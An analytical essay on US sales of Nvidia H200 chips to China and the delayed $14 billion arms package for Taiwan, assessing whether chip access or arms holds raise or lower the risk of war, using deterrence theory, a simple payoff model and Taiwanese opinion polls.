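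Sales to China can also leave fewer chips for American companies. CNAS points out that TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as Blackwell, and that demand for both far exceeds what TSMC can supply. But Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock around the start of 2026, according to ServerNews, so the first sales may not have displaced much new production. Neither country benefits from 600,000 of those chips while they sit idle in Hong Kong.

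### Do sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang and the administration defended the H200 sales as they had defended the H20 sales, by arguing that selling the chips keeps Chinese programmers on American technology and takes customers from Huawei. David Sacks said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

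This argument has some merit. DeepSeek's failed training run shows how hard it is to leave Nvidia's software. Epoch AI also describes how a shortage of Nvidia chips could help Huawei. Chinese AI companies would have to use Huawei's chips and report the faults they found, and Huawei would use those reports to improve its software and later chips.

But a shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and it can sell nearly all of them. IFP expects that even Huawei's peak production will fall well short of Chinese demand. An H200 sold to China therefore adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. This could change towards the end of the decade if Chinese factories make enough memory for Huawei to need more buyers, which would strengthen Huang's argument.

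The administration's other reason for the sales was its judgement that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). This reason also weakened its case, because if Huawei's systems are that good, Chinese companies have less reason to stay with Nvidia, and if they are not, the H200 gives China something it lacks.

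The judgement was partly right about systems, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many more of them, but it was wrong about quantity. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, replied that total computing power was what mattered, and that Huawei's gains came from foreign parts it had obtained illegally. He expected Huawei's next chip to be a step backwards once the company had to rely on Chinese factories. That chip, the 950PR, was worse in one respect, with only half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor.

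Beijing's import limits are the best evidence on Huang's dependence argument, and they mostly count against it. As with the H20, the prospect of dependence gave Beijing a reason to keep the chips out. Phelix Lee, a Morningstar analyst, thinks Huang's own arguments alerted Beijing to the danger, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*.

Beijing also wants domestic suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology in a $295 billion data centre programme. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%. By then Washington had been allowing H200 sales for half a year. If Beijing protects Huawei's market even when Washington wants to sell, the export controls can't be the only thing protecting it.

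Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that H200 sales could keep China dependent "a delusion". *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that a period of easy access doesn't change Beijing's plans to make its own chips, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut it off again at any time.

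### Do sales feed China's AI companies and military?

In *Business opportunity or security threat?*, Myre reports that the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch compared the policy to "selling rockets to the Soviet Union to win the moon race". Alperovitch and McGuire argue that the chips will strengthen Chinese AI companies and, through them, China's armed forces and intelligence services.

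Chinese companies do need the chips. Around the start of 2026 they had ordered more than 2 million H200s, and even Beijing let some in for training. The new limits on renting American computing power abroad could delay their models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

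Beijing's limits also complicate the critics' case, because they kept the damage small. James Mulvenon, an expert on China's military who supported earlier sanctions, expected this in December 2025, since Beijing had made clear that it did not want to depend on Nvidia in the long run. But the critics were judging Washington's offer, which was far larger than what China accepted.

Much less is known about military use. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that the Justice Department has described chips like the H200 as "integral to modern military applications". FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls, says there is clear evidence that companies within China's military industry gained access to much more American computing power than they could have bought at home. That evidence concerns a breach of the export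 controls, not the licensed sales. There is no publicly known case of the Chinese military using an H200 that Nvidia sold under licence.

Military use of the chips would be hard to detect. The January rule requires exporters to certify that military users will not get access to them, but CNAS considers this almost impossible to enforce, because a buyer can move the chips or let the military use them remotely. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the security services. CNAS cites research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies with no declared state ownership.

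The small number of deliveries is less reassuring about military use than about the wider AI race. Training models that can compete with America's takes tens of thousands of chips, but an army could run a finished model for intelligence or targeting on far fewer. Smugglers have already brought in so many chips that it would not need licensed H200s for this.

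## Whether access to chips gives China a reason to keep the peace

Some supporters of chip sales argue that they make a war over Taiwan less likely. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so if China buys them, attacking the island would cut off its own supply. Without access to the chips, it has less to lose. This is the silicon shield argument applied to China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. Jensen Huang makes a different argument for the sales, that they help the United States keep its lead.

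Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, has developed the argument since Biden imposed chip controls in October 2022. That month, in Stratechery's *Chips and China*, he asked what use TSMC would be to China once China could no longer buy its best chips. In February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's top chips and letting Huawei order from TSMC again. He welcomed the H200 decision in January 2026. RealClearMarkets' *Taiwan and TSMC Make the World Safer by the Day* (2026) goes further, arguing that Huang's critics "should be cheering" him. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, also thought Washington should let China use the chips as a calculated risk, according to Computerworld's *Taiwan’s ‘silicon shield’ is cracking as US-China chip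 war rages*.

### The argument step by step

1. China needs advanced chips that only TSMC can make in large numbers.
2. An attack on Taiwan would end that supply.
3. China's leaders would count this loss when deciding whether to attack.
4. Export controls take the loss out of the calculation, because China cannot lose what it no longer has. They also push China to develop substitutes.
5. Chip sales put the loss back, and they do not strengthen China's military enough to outweigh it.

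McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, argues that the more chip controls China already faces in peacetime, the less it would suffer from losing Taiwan's chips in a war. Tighter controls therefore make the threat of cutting off supplies a weaker deterrent.

Thompson also argues, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, that China has had good reason to wait because its strength relative to the United States grows every year. But if only the United States had AI that could decide a war, he warns, waiting would become dangerous for China, and its best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. Thompson was replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He answers that American AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that China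 can easily hit. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* similarly argues that a long shortage of computing power gives China a growing incentive to act before the American lead becomes too large to overcome.

Thompson would combine the sales with a stricter ban on chipmaking machines, so that China could buy advanced chips but not make them. Matt Pottinger, a critic of the H200 sales, accepts part of this logic. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), he wrote that restricting the machines could prolong China's reliance on imported chips and help deter an attack. He compared this to letting China buy oil but not become OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. But he wanted to keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers and advanced weapons, so his argument supports selling China ordinary chips, not H200s.

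### When an attack would pay

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. An attack pays for Beijing if

pV − C > S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the value Beijing places on controlling Taiwan. C is what Beijing would lose from the war, including interrupted trade. S is the value of staying at peace, including the future trade Beijing expects. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

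| Case | p | V | C | S | Value of attacking (pV − C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip sales | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 15 | 10 | Peace is better by 5 |
| Sales raise C and S | 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 17 | 8 | Peace is better by 9 |
| The chips also raise p | 0.6 | 100 | 42 | 17 | 18 | Attack is better by 1 |

In this example, the sales add 4 to the case for peace, 2 through C and 2 through S. Because V is 100, each percentage point increase in China's chance of success adds 1 to the case for attacking. The sales make peace more secure only if they raise that chance by less than 4 percentage points. If V were 200, the limit would be 2 points. The more Beijing values Taiwan, the smaller the military benefit needed to cancel the benefit of trade. Beijing probably values Taiwan far more than any purchase of chips.

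Thompson's second danger lowers S, because peace is worth less to a government that expects its rival to dominate it later. In this example, attacking is worth 10 without chip sales, so if fear of American AI reduced S from 15 to below 10, China would gain more by attacking than by keeping the peace.

In the model, an attack is a single choice, but a blockade, a missile strike on TSMC and an invasion would differ in their chances of success and in how much they would hurt China. China could destroy the factories much more easily than it could occupy Taiwan.

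### Expected trade and shifting power

Dale Copeland, a professor of international relations at the University of Virginia, argues that dependence on trade restrains a country only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect other countries to cut them off, the same dependence gives them a reason to fight before they decline. In the model, S depends on what Beijing expects to be able to buy in future, and current sales matter only as a guide to future access.

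*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) compares China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for imported oil. Japan came to depend on foreign trade between 1880 and 1930, and Britain, France and the United States then closed their markets. Japan went to war after the American oil embargo of 1941. Copeland warns that Chinese officials might seize Taiwan if they suspected that Washington would cut off China's supply of chips. Like Thompson, he recommends assuring Beijing of access to chips but not to the machines that make them.

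Biden's controls came less than two months later and are a rough test of whether losing access to chips would lead China to attack Taiwan. China lost legal access to the best AI chips and has not attacked in the four years since. But the controls left most Taiwanese chips on sale, so they were a much smaller shock than the embargo was to Japan. The lack of an attack shows that a partial cut-off is not enough by itself to start a war, but it doesn't show what a complete one would do.

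The comparison with oil is also weaker because an AI chip keeps working for years, while a navy has to replace the oil it burns. After an attack, China would lose its future purchases but keep the chips already in its data centres, so each delivery would make a later cut-off easier to endure for a while.

A second body of theory explains why the two governments can't simply agree to exchange chips for peace. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states sometimes fight anyway, according to *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), is the "commitment problem", in which a government cannot make a believable promise about what it will do later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces this to large, rapid shifts in power. The side that is growing stronger can promise its rival generous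 terms, but it will want to break the promise once it is strong. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

The theory can count for or against chip sales, depending on which side is gaining. If American AI is pulling far ahead, China has reason to fight early, as Thompson fears. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence. If imported chips help China catch up, China cannot commit itself to using its new strength peacefully. Powell finds the same problem when states bargain over things that affect their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A deal trading chips for peace would have this weakness, because the US would hand over computing power now in return for restraint that China could abandon later.

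But Powell's mechanism depends on a large shift, and so far the H200 has not caused one in either direction. The chips Nvidia sold in its main quarter of deliveries equal about 2% of China's AI computing power, which is too little for blocking them to make China desperate or for delivering them to make it strong.

Standard versions of the theory also imply that a rising state will keep the peace because it gains by waiting. This might be a reason to allow chip sales, which would help China keep rising. However, *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War and fought anyway, so growth alone does not guarantee that a state will wait.

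### What past trade suggests

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports that trade still deters military conflict, but that the kind of goods matters more than the amount. Goods deter conflict when a country has no substitute for them. Russia sold Europe a great deal of energy but still invaded Ukraine in 2022, and afterwards it found other buyers. Copeland adds that Europe depended on Russian gas more than Russia depended on European customers, which made Moscow more confident.

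Pham and Scholten describe the kind of goods that deter attack, and advanced chips fit that description much better than oil or gas. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so an invader who captured its factories could not simply run them. ASML can also reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely. McKinney is less confident about relying on this, because China could first cut the 15 cables that link Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese engineers would probably get the machines working well enough eventually. But even in his account, China would go without the chips for a long time, so the claim that an attack would end the supply is well supported.

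China has also shown that it values these imports. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing fired missiles and held large military exercises. Copeland notes that its economic retaliation fell largely on Taiwanese farm goods and did not include chips. This shows that China did not want to interrupt its own supply, but it is weaker evidence that the supply prevented an invasion, since there is no sign that Beijing was about to invade.

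General findings that link trade to peace need similar caution, because some of the link probably comes from peace encouraging trade. Governments that expect to fight may reduce their trade first, and friendly governments trade more easily.

### Does China depend on the chips it can buy?

The weakest part of the argument for sales is its assumption that China is willing to depend on them. Beijing has restricted its own companies' purchases of the H200, and it wanted self-sufficiency long before the chip controls. Pottinger cites 2014 guidelines that aimed for domestic factories to meet 70% of China's chip demand by 2025. The controls may have made this effort more urgent, as Thompson argues, but it has continued even though some of them have been lifted.

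Another drawback for Beijing is that buying American chips gives Washington information it would not get if Chinese companies bought domestic ones. Domino Theory points out that every Chinese order for H200s goes through Nvidia to the US government, which learns who is buying and how many.

Beijing's restrictions are also evidence against Thompson's fear of an early attack. A government that thought it was falling irrecoverably behind in military AI would be unlikely to leave about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. China's leaders may be underestimating the American lead or expecting Huawei to close it, but in either case they are not acting with urgency.

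### The size of the loss

Licensed chip sales to China are small compared with the cost of a war. A year of sales at the rate of Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter would total $9.6 billion. McKinney quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, as saying that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. The chip sales would be less than 0.5% of that.

This comparison is rough, because Flournoy's figure covers every country and a chip can be worth much more to its buyer than its price. But even if the chips were worth 10 times their price to China, the percentage would be under 5%, before counting sanctions, military losses or the danger of nuclear war.

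Other trade gives Beijing far more to lose. According to Copeland, China got over 90% of its high-tech chips from Taiwan in 2022, along with many simpler ones. It also relies on imported oil and on selling manufactured goods abroad. He thought sanctions as broad as those on Russia would devastate its economy. RealClearMarkets bases its case for peace partly on American consumers and finance, which it credits with much of China's economic strength. If that is right, war would already be extremely expensive for China without any H200s, and selling it more chips would add very little to that expense.

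Chips could also make Taiwan a more attractive target, which would raise V. In 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. This fits Copeland's warning, but Chen was not announcing government policy. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, considers Taiwan's chip industry a weak incentive to invade. Beijing claimed the island long before TSMC existed, so most of V must come from other things. McKinney replies that chips can still matter, because a government may hold an aim for decades without ever judging that the gains from pursuing it would outweigh the losses.

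### Access that Washington can withdraw

Chip sales give Beijing a reason to keep the peace only if it believes they will last, and it has little reason to believe that. Washington reversed its H20 ban within about three months, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security set its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres to take effect three days after announcing it. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that developers at Chinese AI companies now worry that Washington will restrict their models too.

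The coming change in Congress adds to the doubt. In the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls and that Beijing sensed "a storm coming".

The payment condition might make access slightly more secure, since a government that takes 25% of the sales has a reason to let them continue. But it also shows that access depends on a bargain with one president, who can change the price or end the arrangement. Pham and Scholten criticise this kind of inconsistency and would prefer narrow controls with expiry dates and published conditions for lifting them. Such controls would give Beijing some reason to expect trade to continue. None of the H200 terms promises China continued access in return for restraint towards Taiwan.

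### Whether the chips would help China win

Supporters of the sales have to assume that the chips add little to China's chance of success in an attack on Taiwan. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who worked on AI weapons at the US Defense Department, doubts this. He told NPR that the US and Chinese governments both consider advanced chips "foundational to the future of military superiority", and that billions of dollars' worth have already reached China, including some now at military AI research organisations (NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026)). According to Domino Theory, Taiwan and the United States would have less warning of an attack if AI cut the time China needs to plan and carry out a military exercise from days to hours.

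Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much a given number of chips would raise the chance that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan succeeds. Success also depends on ships, missiles, supplies and the American response, and China's military can already use smuggled and domestic chips. The licensed H200s delivered so far have probably changed its chances very little.

They have probably changed C and S very little too, so their net effect on the risk of war is close to zero and could be in either direction. Much larger sales, especially of Blackwell chips, would be a bigger gamble. Beijing would have more to lose, but it could stockpile chips in response, and any military advantage would matter a lot because Beijing values Taiwan so highly.

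### Whether chips explain the calm since the truce

Relations between Washington and Beijing have been calmer since the truce of October 2025, but the timing gives little reason to credit sales of the H200 chip. The truce came more than five weeks before Trump announced the sales and about 10 months before the first chips arrived.

The calm also lasted through the week in November 2026 when BIS issued its data centre rule and Nvidia disclosed its halt in shipments. On 18 November Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen with a hug, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to NDTV. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called their meeting the "friendliest, most positive" of the year, but did not expect it to change the two countries' strategic competition.

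Fear of losing more access may still have influenced Beijing. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought that China urgently needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should therefore avoid reimposing its own controls on rare earths. This somewhat supports the idea that a government with something to lose behaves more carefully. But the restraint she describes concerns trade, and the threat of further controls explains it better than the H200 sales do.

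China's drills and almost daily military activity around Taiwan continued after Trump announced the H200 sales and after the first chips arrived.

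## Whether bargaining over Taiwan weakens deterrence

The chip sales have given Beijing little new reason to keep the peace, but holding back arms from Taiwan could make an attack look easier. Taiwan would have fewer weapons, Beijing might doubt that the United States would fight, and people in Taiwan might lose some of their will to resist. The evidence about the weapons is fairly good, and there is a year of opinion polls about morale, but Beijing's beliefs are much harder to know.

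### What the held weapons would do

The $14 billion package would supply central parts of T-Dome, the layered air defence system Taiwan is developing. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command and control system and a 360-degree radar, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). An attack would probably begin with missile and air strikes on Taiwan's airfields, radars and ports. Patriots can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and the command system would help Taiwan's batteries work together. All-round radar coverage matters because Chinese ships and aircraft now operate east of the island as well as in the strait.

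Air defences would help the rocket launchers and howitzers in the December 2025 package survive long enough to fire at landing craft, so the earlier purchase is less useful without them. They would not stop an invasion by themselves. Taiwan already has some air defences. It is upgrading its older Patriot units and buying 102 extended-range interceptors, according to UA.News' *Taiwan reports delays in deliveries of torpedoes, AGM-154C and F-16V*.

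Even if Trump approved the package today, Taiwan would wait years for most of it. Most of the dates below come from *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026). The glide bomb's 2017 notification comes from the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan's overdue US arms orders will arrive soon*, and its new delivery date comes from UA.News.

| Weapon | Congress notified | Expected delivery |
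|---|---|---|
| AGM-154C glide bombs | 2017 | Complete in 2028 |
| Harpoon coastal defence missiles | October 2020 | First batch by the end of 2026 |
| Anti-tank missiles | December 2025 | Complete in September 2030 |
| Howitzers | December 2025 | Starting in 2030 |
| HIMARS rocket launchers (second order) | December 2025 | Complete in December 2032 |

The anti-tank missiles should arrive just under five years after notification, and the HIMARS launchers after seven. At that pace, Taiwan would receive the last of the $14 billion package between late 2031 and late 2033. Some of the Patriot interceptors might come sooner, since factories are already making them.

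The hold has therefore not deprived Taiwan of any missiles so far. It will affect deliveries in the early 2030s, and the delay may exceed the 11 months the package has waited for Trump, because other buyers can get ahead in the queue. Jeff Abramson of the Center for International Policy told ABC 17 News that delivery times depend partly on American needs and on which customers have priority. On 30 October the administration notified Congress of a sale of 500 PAC-3 interceptors to Ukraine, nearly five times as many as Taiwan has on order. That sale also makes it harder to argue that Taiwan's package must wait because munitions are scarce.

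By October 2026, the United States had notified Congress of $30.16 billion in arms that Taiwan had not fully received, excluding the $14 billion package. F-16 fighters account for $8 billion of that total, and only two of the 66 had arrived. Taiwan's defence ministry considers just three of its 24 American arms programmes delayed, but O'Connor and colleagues assess the programmes much less favourably.

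Taiwan's legislature caused some of the delay. In March, its failure to agree on a special defence budget was already holding up arms purchases worth more than $10 billion, according to O'Connor, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, March 2026 Update*. Over the next few years, slow weapons production and Taiwanese budget disputes will probably affect the island's defences more than Trump's hold will.

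Su Tzu-yun, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, is more worried. He told AFP that Taiwan was "racing against time" because a weapon is useful only after production, delivery and training. He is right that lost time is hard to recover. Trump could limit the loss by releasing the most urgent items first. eNCA reports that a US official recently said the chances of splitting the package had "gone way up".

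### Whether backing down costs credibility

Deterrence also depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do. Scholars have argued for decades about whether a country that gives way once will face more demands, as many politicians assume.

Daryl Press's *The Credibility of Power* (2004) tests whether past retreats destroy credibility, using the case of Germany in the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. If they do, German leaders should have dismissed later British and French threats because of those retreats. Press found that they looked at the military balance instead, believing the threats when it favoured the Allies and no longer believing them when it shifted towards Germany.

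Jonathan Mercer (2018) concludes in *Reputation and International Politics* that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues on psychological grounds that leaders usually attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of that crisis, so they don't conclude that the adversary will retreat next time.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reached the opposite conclusion from statistics on military disputes between states. They compared countries that had yielded in a dispute the previous year with countries that had not yielded for 10 years. After allowing for how often each country got into disputes, they found that:

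- a country that had yielded was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge;
- the increase was about 60% when they counted only challengers that had not been part of the earlier dispute;
- a country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge;
- replacing the leader who had yielded made no clear difference.

They also explain why Press might have missed the effect. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an opponent's past behaviour to judge how much it cares about the issue, so they no longer need to mention that behaviour. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister inferred from Britain's behaviour over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for a colonial possession. Britain did fight, which shows that a reputation for weakness can start a war even when the reputation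 is wrong.

These figures do not apply directly to the arms package, because Trump has delayed a sale, which is very different from yielding in a military confrontation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found only weak evidence that giving way on other matters invites challenges over territory. A concession might do little harm if Beijing regards it as part of a trade negotiation, but it could do much more if Beijing regards it as a retreat over Taiwan.

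Trump's statements could also weaken US credibility under Press's theory, which holds that leaders judge credibility by present power and present stakes. By saying that Taiwan's weapons depended on China, Trump suggested that he might accept less security for Taiwan in return for something else. After the May summit he also said that the last thing the United States needed was a war 9,500 miles away, according to UDN's *2026兩岸關係大調查／川習會前的台灣民意* (2026). Beijing can draw conclusions about the US stake in Taiwan from these statements without studying his record. The two theories differ more about what happens after he leaves office. Press's theory implies that a successor with enough military power and a clear interest in Taiwan would be believable again, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's implies that some of the damage would probably remain.

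Beijing can infer only so much, though. Calling something a bargaining chip does not reveal what Washington would demand in return, which might be more than Beijing would ever concede. A president who delays weapons might also still send forces in a war. American voters would not necessarily object. Focus Taiwan's *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents in a June survey considered Taiwan's security important to America's own. American experts disagree about how a president would respond to an attack, as Defense Priorities notes, so Beijing can hardly be certain.

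UDN's commentary argues that all of China's strategic planning assumes American intervention. If so, Trump's remarks may have changed the plans very little, but they could still affect China's decision whether to carry them out.

Outside observers think Xi has gained something. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group told Reuters that China had won "additional strategic space", including on Taiwan (The Standard, 2026). Gibbs believes that Trump's hesitation has done more to divide the United States from its allies than anything Beijing could have arranged. These are reasonable outside views of the bargaining, but nobody has published evidence that Xi now thinks the United States is less likely to fight.

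### Morale in Taiwan

Taiwanese confidence in Washington was low well before Trump called the arms package a negotiating chip. In January 2026, 34% of respondents to an Academia Sinica survey saw the United States as a credible country, down from 45% in 2021, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help* (2026). In an April survey for Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* (2026), 24% of respondents considered the United States a trustworthy ally. About 35% thought it was likely to help if China attacked, and 40% thought it was unlikely to.

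Low trust in Washington does not seem to mean a low will to resist. In the January survey, 58.7% said they would resist an invasion without American intervention, and 56.5% said they would with it. The gap is too small to mean much, but if American help made a large difference to people's willingness, the second figure should have been clearly higher. (Answers of this kind may exaggerate. IGCC's *Does Taiwan have the will to defend itself?* warns that some people say they would fight because it sounds patriotic.)

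Polls taken after the May summit show doubt about Trump more clearly than despair. At the end of that month, the Institute for National Defense and Security Research asked 1,127 people for the most important way to keep Taiwan safe. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US* that almost 45% chose building up Taiwan's own defences, 29.7% chose goodwill towards China and 11.8% chose closer cooperation with the United States. Critics of Trump could fairly cite the last figure, but stronger defences, the most popular answer, would be the least likely choice for a country losing its will to resist.

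In September, UDN found that 47% of respondents expected the United States to send troops to defend Taiwan, a recovery from its previous survey. The same share thought the United States would stop selling arms to Taiwan. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, 60.3% lacked confidence that Trump would protect Taiwan's interests, but 58.3% expected him to approve the $14 billion arms package, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *台民调：六成民众对特朗普维护台湾利益没信心* (2026). Many people evidently distrust him but still expect the weapons. If he refused to sell them, confidence could fall further than it has during the delay.

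These polls asked different questions, so they can't be combined into a single trend. The clearest long-term declines, in the Academia Sinica and Brookings surveys, came before Trump's remark in May. His wider record and Taiwan's own politics must explain at least part of them.

Opinions in the Brookings survey varied with party loyalty. Among supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, 67% thought the United States would come to Taiwan's aid, while 63% of Kuomintang supporters were sceptical. President Lai's proposed $40 billion defence budget had 87% support in the first group and 27% in the second. People who backed the budget were also more likely to believe that military spending deters China, although party loyalty could account for both opinions.

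The legislature passed its smaller, $25 billion budget on 8 May, about a week before Trump called the arms a negotiating chip. The vote shows that opposition parties were willing to fund American weapons, but not how they reacted to his remark. Taiwan has kept buying since then. In August its defence ministry signed for more than 2,000 ALTIUS drones from the December 2025 package. Taiwan's willingness to buy will face a harder test if the $14 billion package is still pending when the legislature next has to fund American arms.

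### The case for reassuring Beijing

Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, three American specialists on China, give a strong reason to doubt that every concession to Beijing is a possible loss. In *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023), they argue that a threat works only if the country it is aimed at can escape punishment by holding back. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "One more step and I shoot" needs an implicit second half, "And if you stop, I won't."

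For deterrence to work over Taiwan, the argument goes, Beijing must believe it can hold off attacking without losing the island for good. If it expects Washington to support permanent separation whatever China does, it has nothing to gain by waiting and may prefer even a war with very heavy losses. More weapons would not remove the fear of losing Taiwan and could add to it.

Glaser has proposed telling Beijing that, as long as China refrains from force, Washington will not support Taiwan's independence or revive its old defence treaty with Taipei (reported in Taipei Times, 2023). Taiwan would lose no weapons if Washington repeated existing policy in this way. Doing so might also influence opinion on the island, because support there for formal independence is limited and sensitive to Washington's position (Buckton, 2026, *Taiwanese prefer peace over outright independence, study shows*).

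This reasoning can also support a temporary hold on the arms package. The weapons would not arrive for years, but Beijing notices the restraint immediately. Deliveries from earlier sales continue, and Taiwan received its first new F-16s just over a week after Xi's visit to Washington. A short delay might therefore calm Beijing during a run of summits without interrupting those deliveries. If Trump then approved the package, the new weapons would arrive perhaps a year later than they would have without the hold.

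That is a serious case for a short hold, but the three specialists do not recommend one. They want Washington to help Taiwan stockpile coastal and air defence weapons, much like those in the delayed package, and to give assurances alongside them. In *Scared Strait*, a reply to their article, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) agree that deterrence needs both threats and assurances. Even the Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity*, which calls for Washington to rule out fighting for Taiwan, says it should keep deterring Beijing by other means. Taiwan's own weapons would matter more under that policy.

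Trump's hold on the arms package also lacks the condition that makes an assurance work. Reagan made any reduction in arms sales to Taiwan conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Trump said only that the package depended on China, without asking for fewer flights, fewer exercises or anything else that would make Taiwan safer. An assurance is meant to reward restraint, but if Kyodo's sources were right that Beijing threatened to cancel Xi's visit over new sales, China may have learned that threats are rewarded. Washington could repair this by announcing that the package would go ahead if China increased its military pressure, but it has not done so.

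### How the effects combine

The model used for chip sales also applies here. Beijing does better by attacking than by keeping the peace if pV − C is greater than S. A delay in arming Taiwan could raise p, China's chance of success, while S, the value of peace, now includes any hope of a political settlement. The numbers are again invented.

| Case | p | V | C | S | Value of attacking (pV − C) | Result |
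|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 15 | 10 | Peace is better by 5 |
| Delay weakens Taiwan's defences | 0.56 | 100 | 40 | 15 | 16 | Attack is better by 1 |
| Delay also raises hope of a settlement | 0.56 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 16 | Peace is better by 4 |

In the last case, hope of a settlement prevents the attack. Peace is still slightly less secure than without the delay, and S would have to rise to 21 to make it equally secure.

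But the two changes would not happen at the same time, so a hold can make war less likely under Trump and more likely under his successor. It could raise Beijing's hopes this year, while the missing missiles would weaken Taiwan only in the early 2030s. If S rises to 20 while p is still 0.5, peace is better by 10. If Beijing's hopes have faded by the time the weapons are missing, it faces the middle case, in which attacking is better than peace.

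A loss of American credibility would weaken deterrence faster than a loss of arms. Suppose Beijing thinks it would have an 80% chance of success against Taiwan alone, a 30% chance if the United States also fought, and that the United States is 60% likely to fight. Its overall chance of success, p, is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.5. If Trump's remarks cut the expected chance of American intervention from 60% to 48%, p rises to 0.56, as in the table, even if Taiwan has just as many missiles. C would probably fall as well, because China would lose less in a war against Taiwan alone. Trump's remarks about Taiwan could therefore matter more in the next few years than when Taiwan's Patriots arrive.

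### What China's military has done

China's most obvious response to the December 2025 arms sale was "Justice Mission 2025", an exercise off Taiwan in the last days of the year (Shorouk News, *تايوان ترصد 11 طائرة عسكرية و8 سفن تابعة للصين حول أراضيها*, 2026). Military flights then fell sharply. By 3 November 2026, Taiwan's defence ministry had counted 2,335 Chinese military aircraft near the island that year, 49% fewer than in the same period of 2025 and 46% fewer than in 2024 (Antena 3, *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește*, 2026). On one day in late October it detected none.

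At sea, however, China increased coastguard patrols near Taiwan in the first half of the year, according to Albee Zhang's *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (2026). In late October Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map showing more than 30 Chinese navy ships and almost 20 vessels from the coastguard and other agencies across the East and South China Seas and the waters east of Taiwan and the Philippines. He called the simultaneous threat to Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines "evident".

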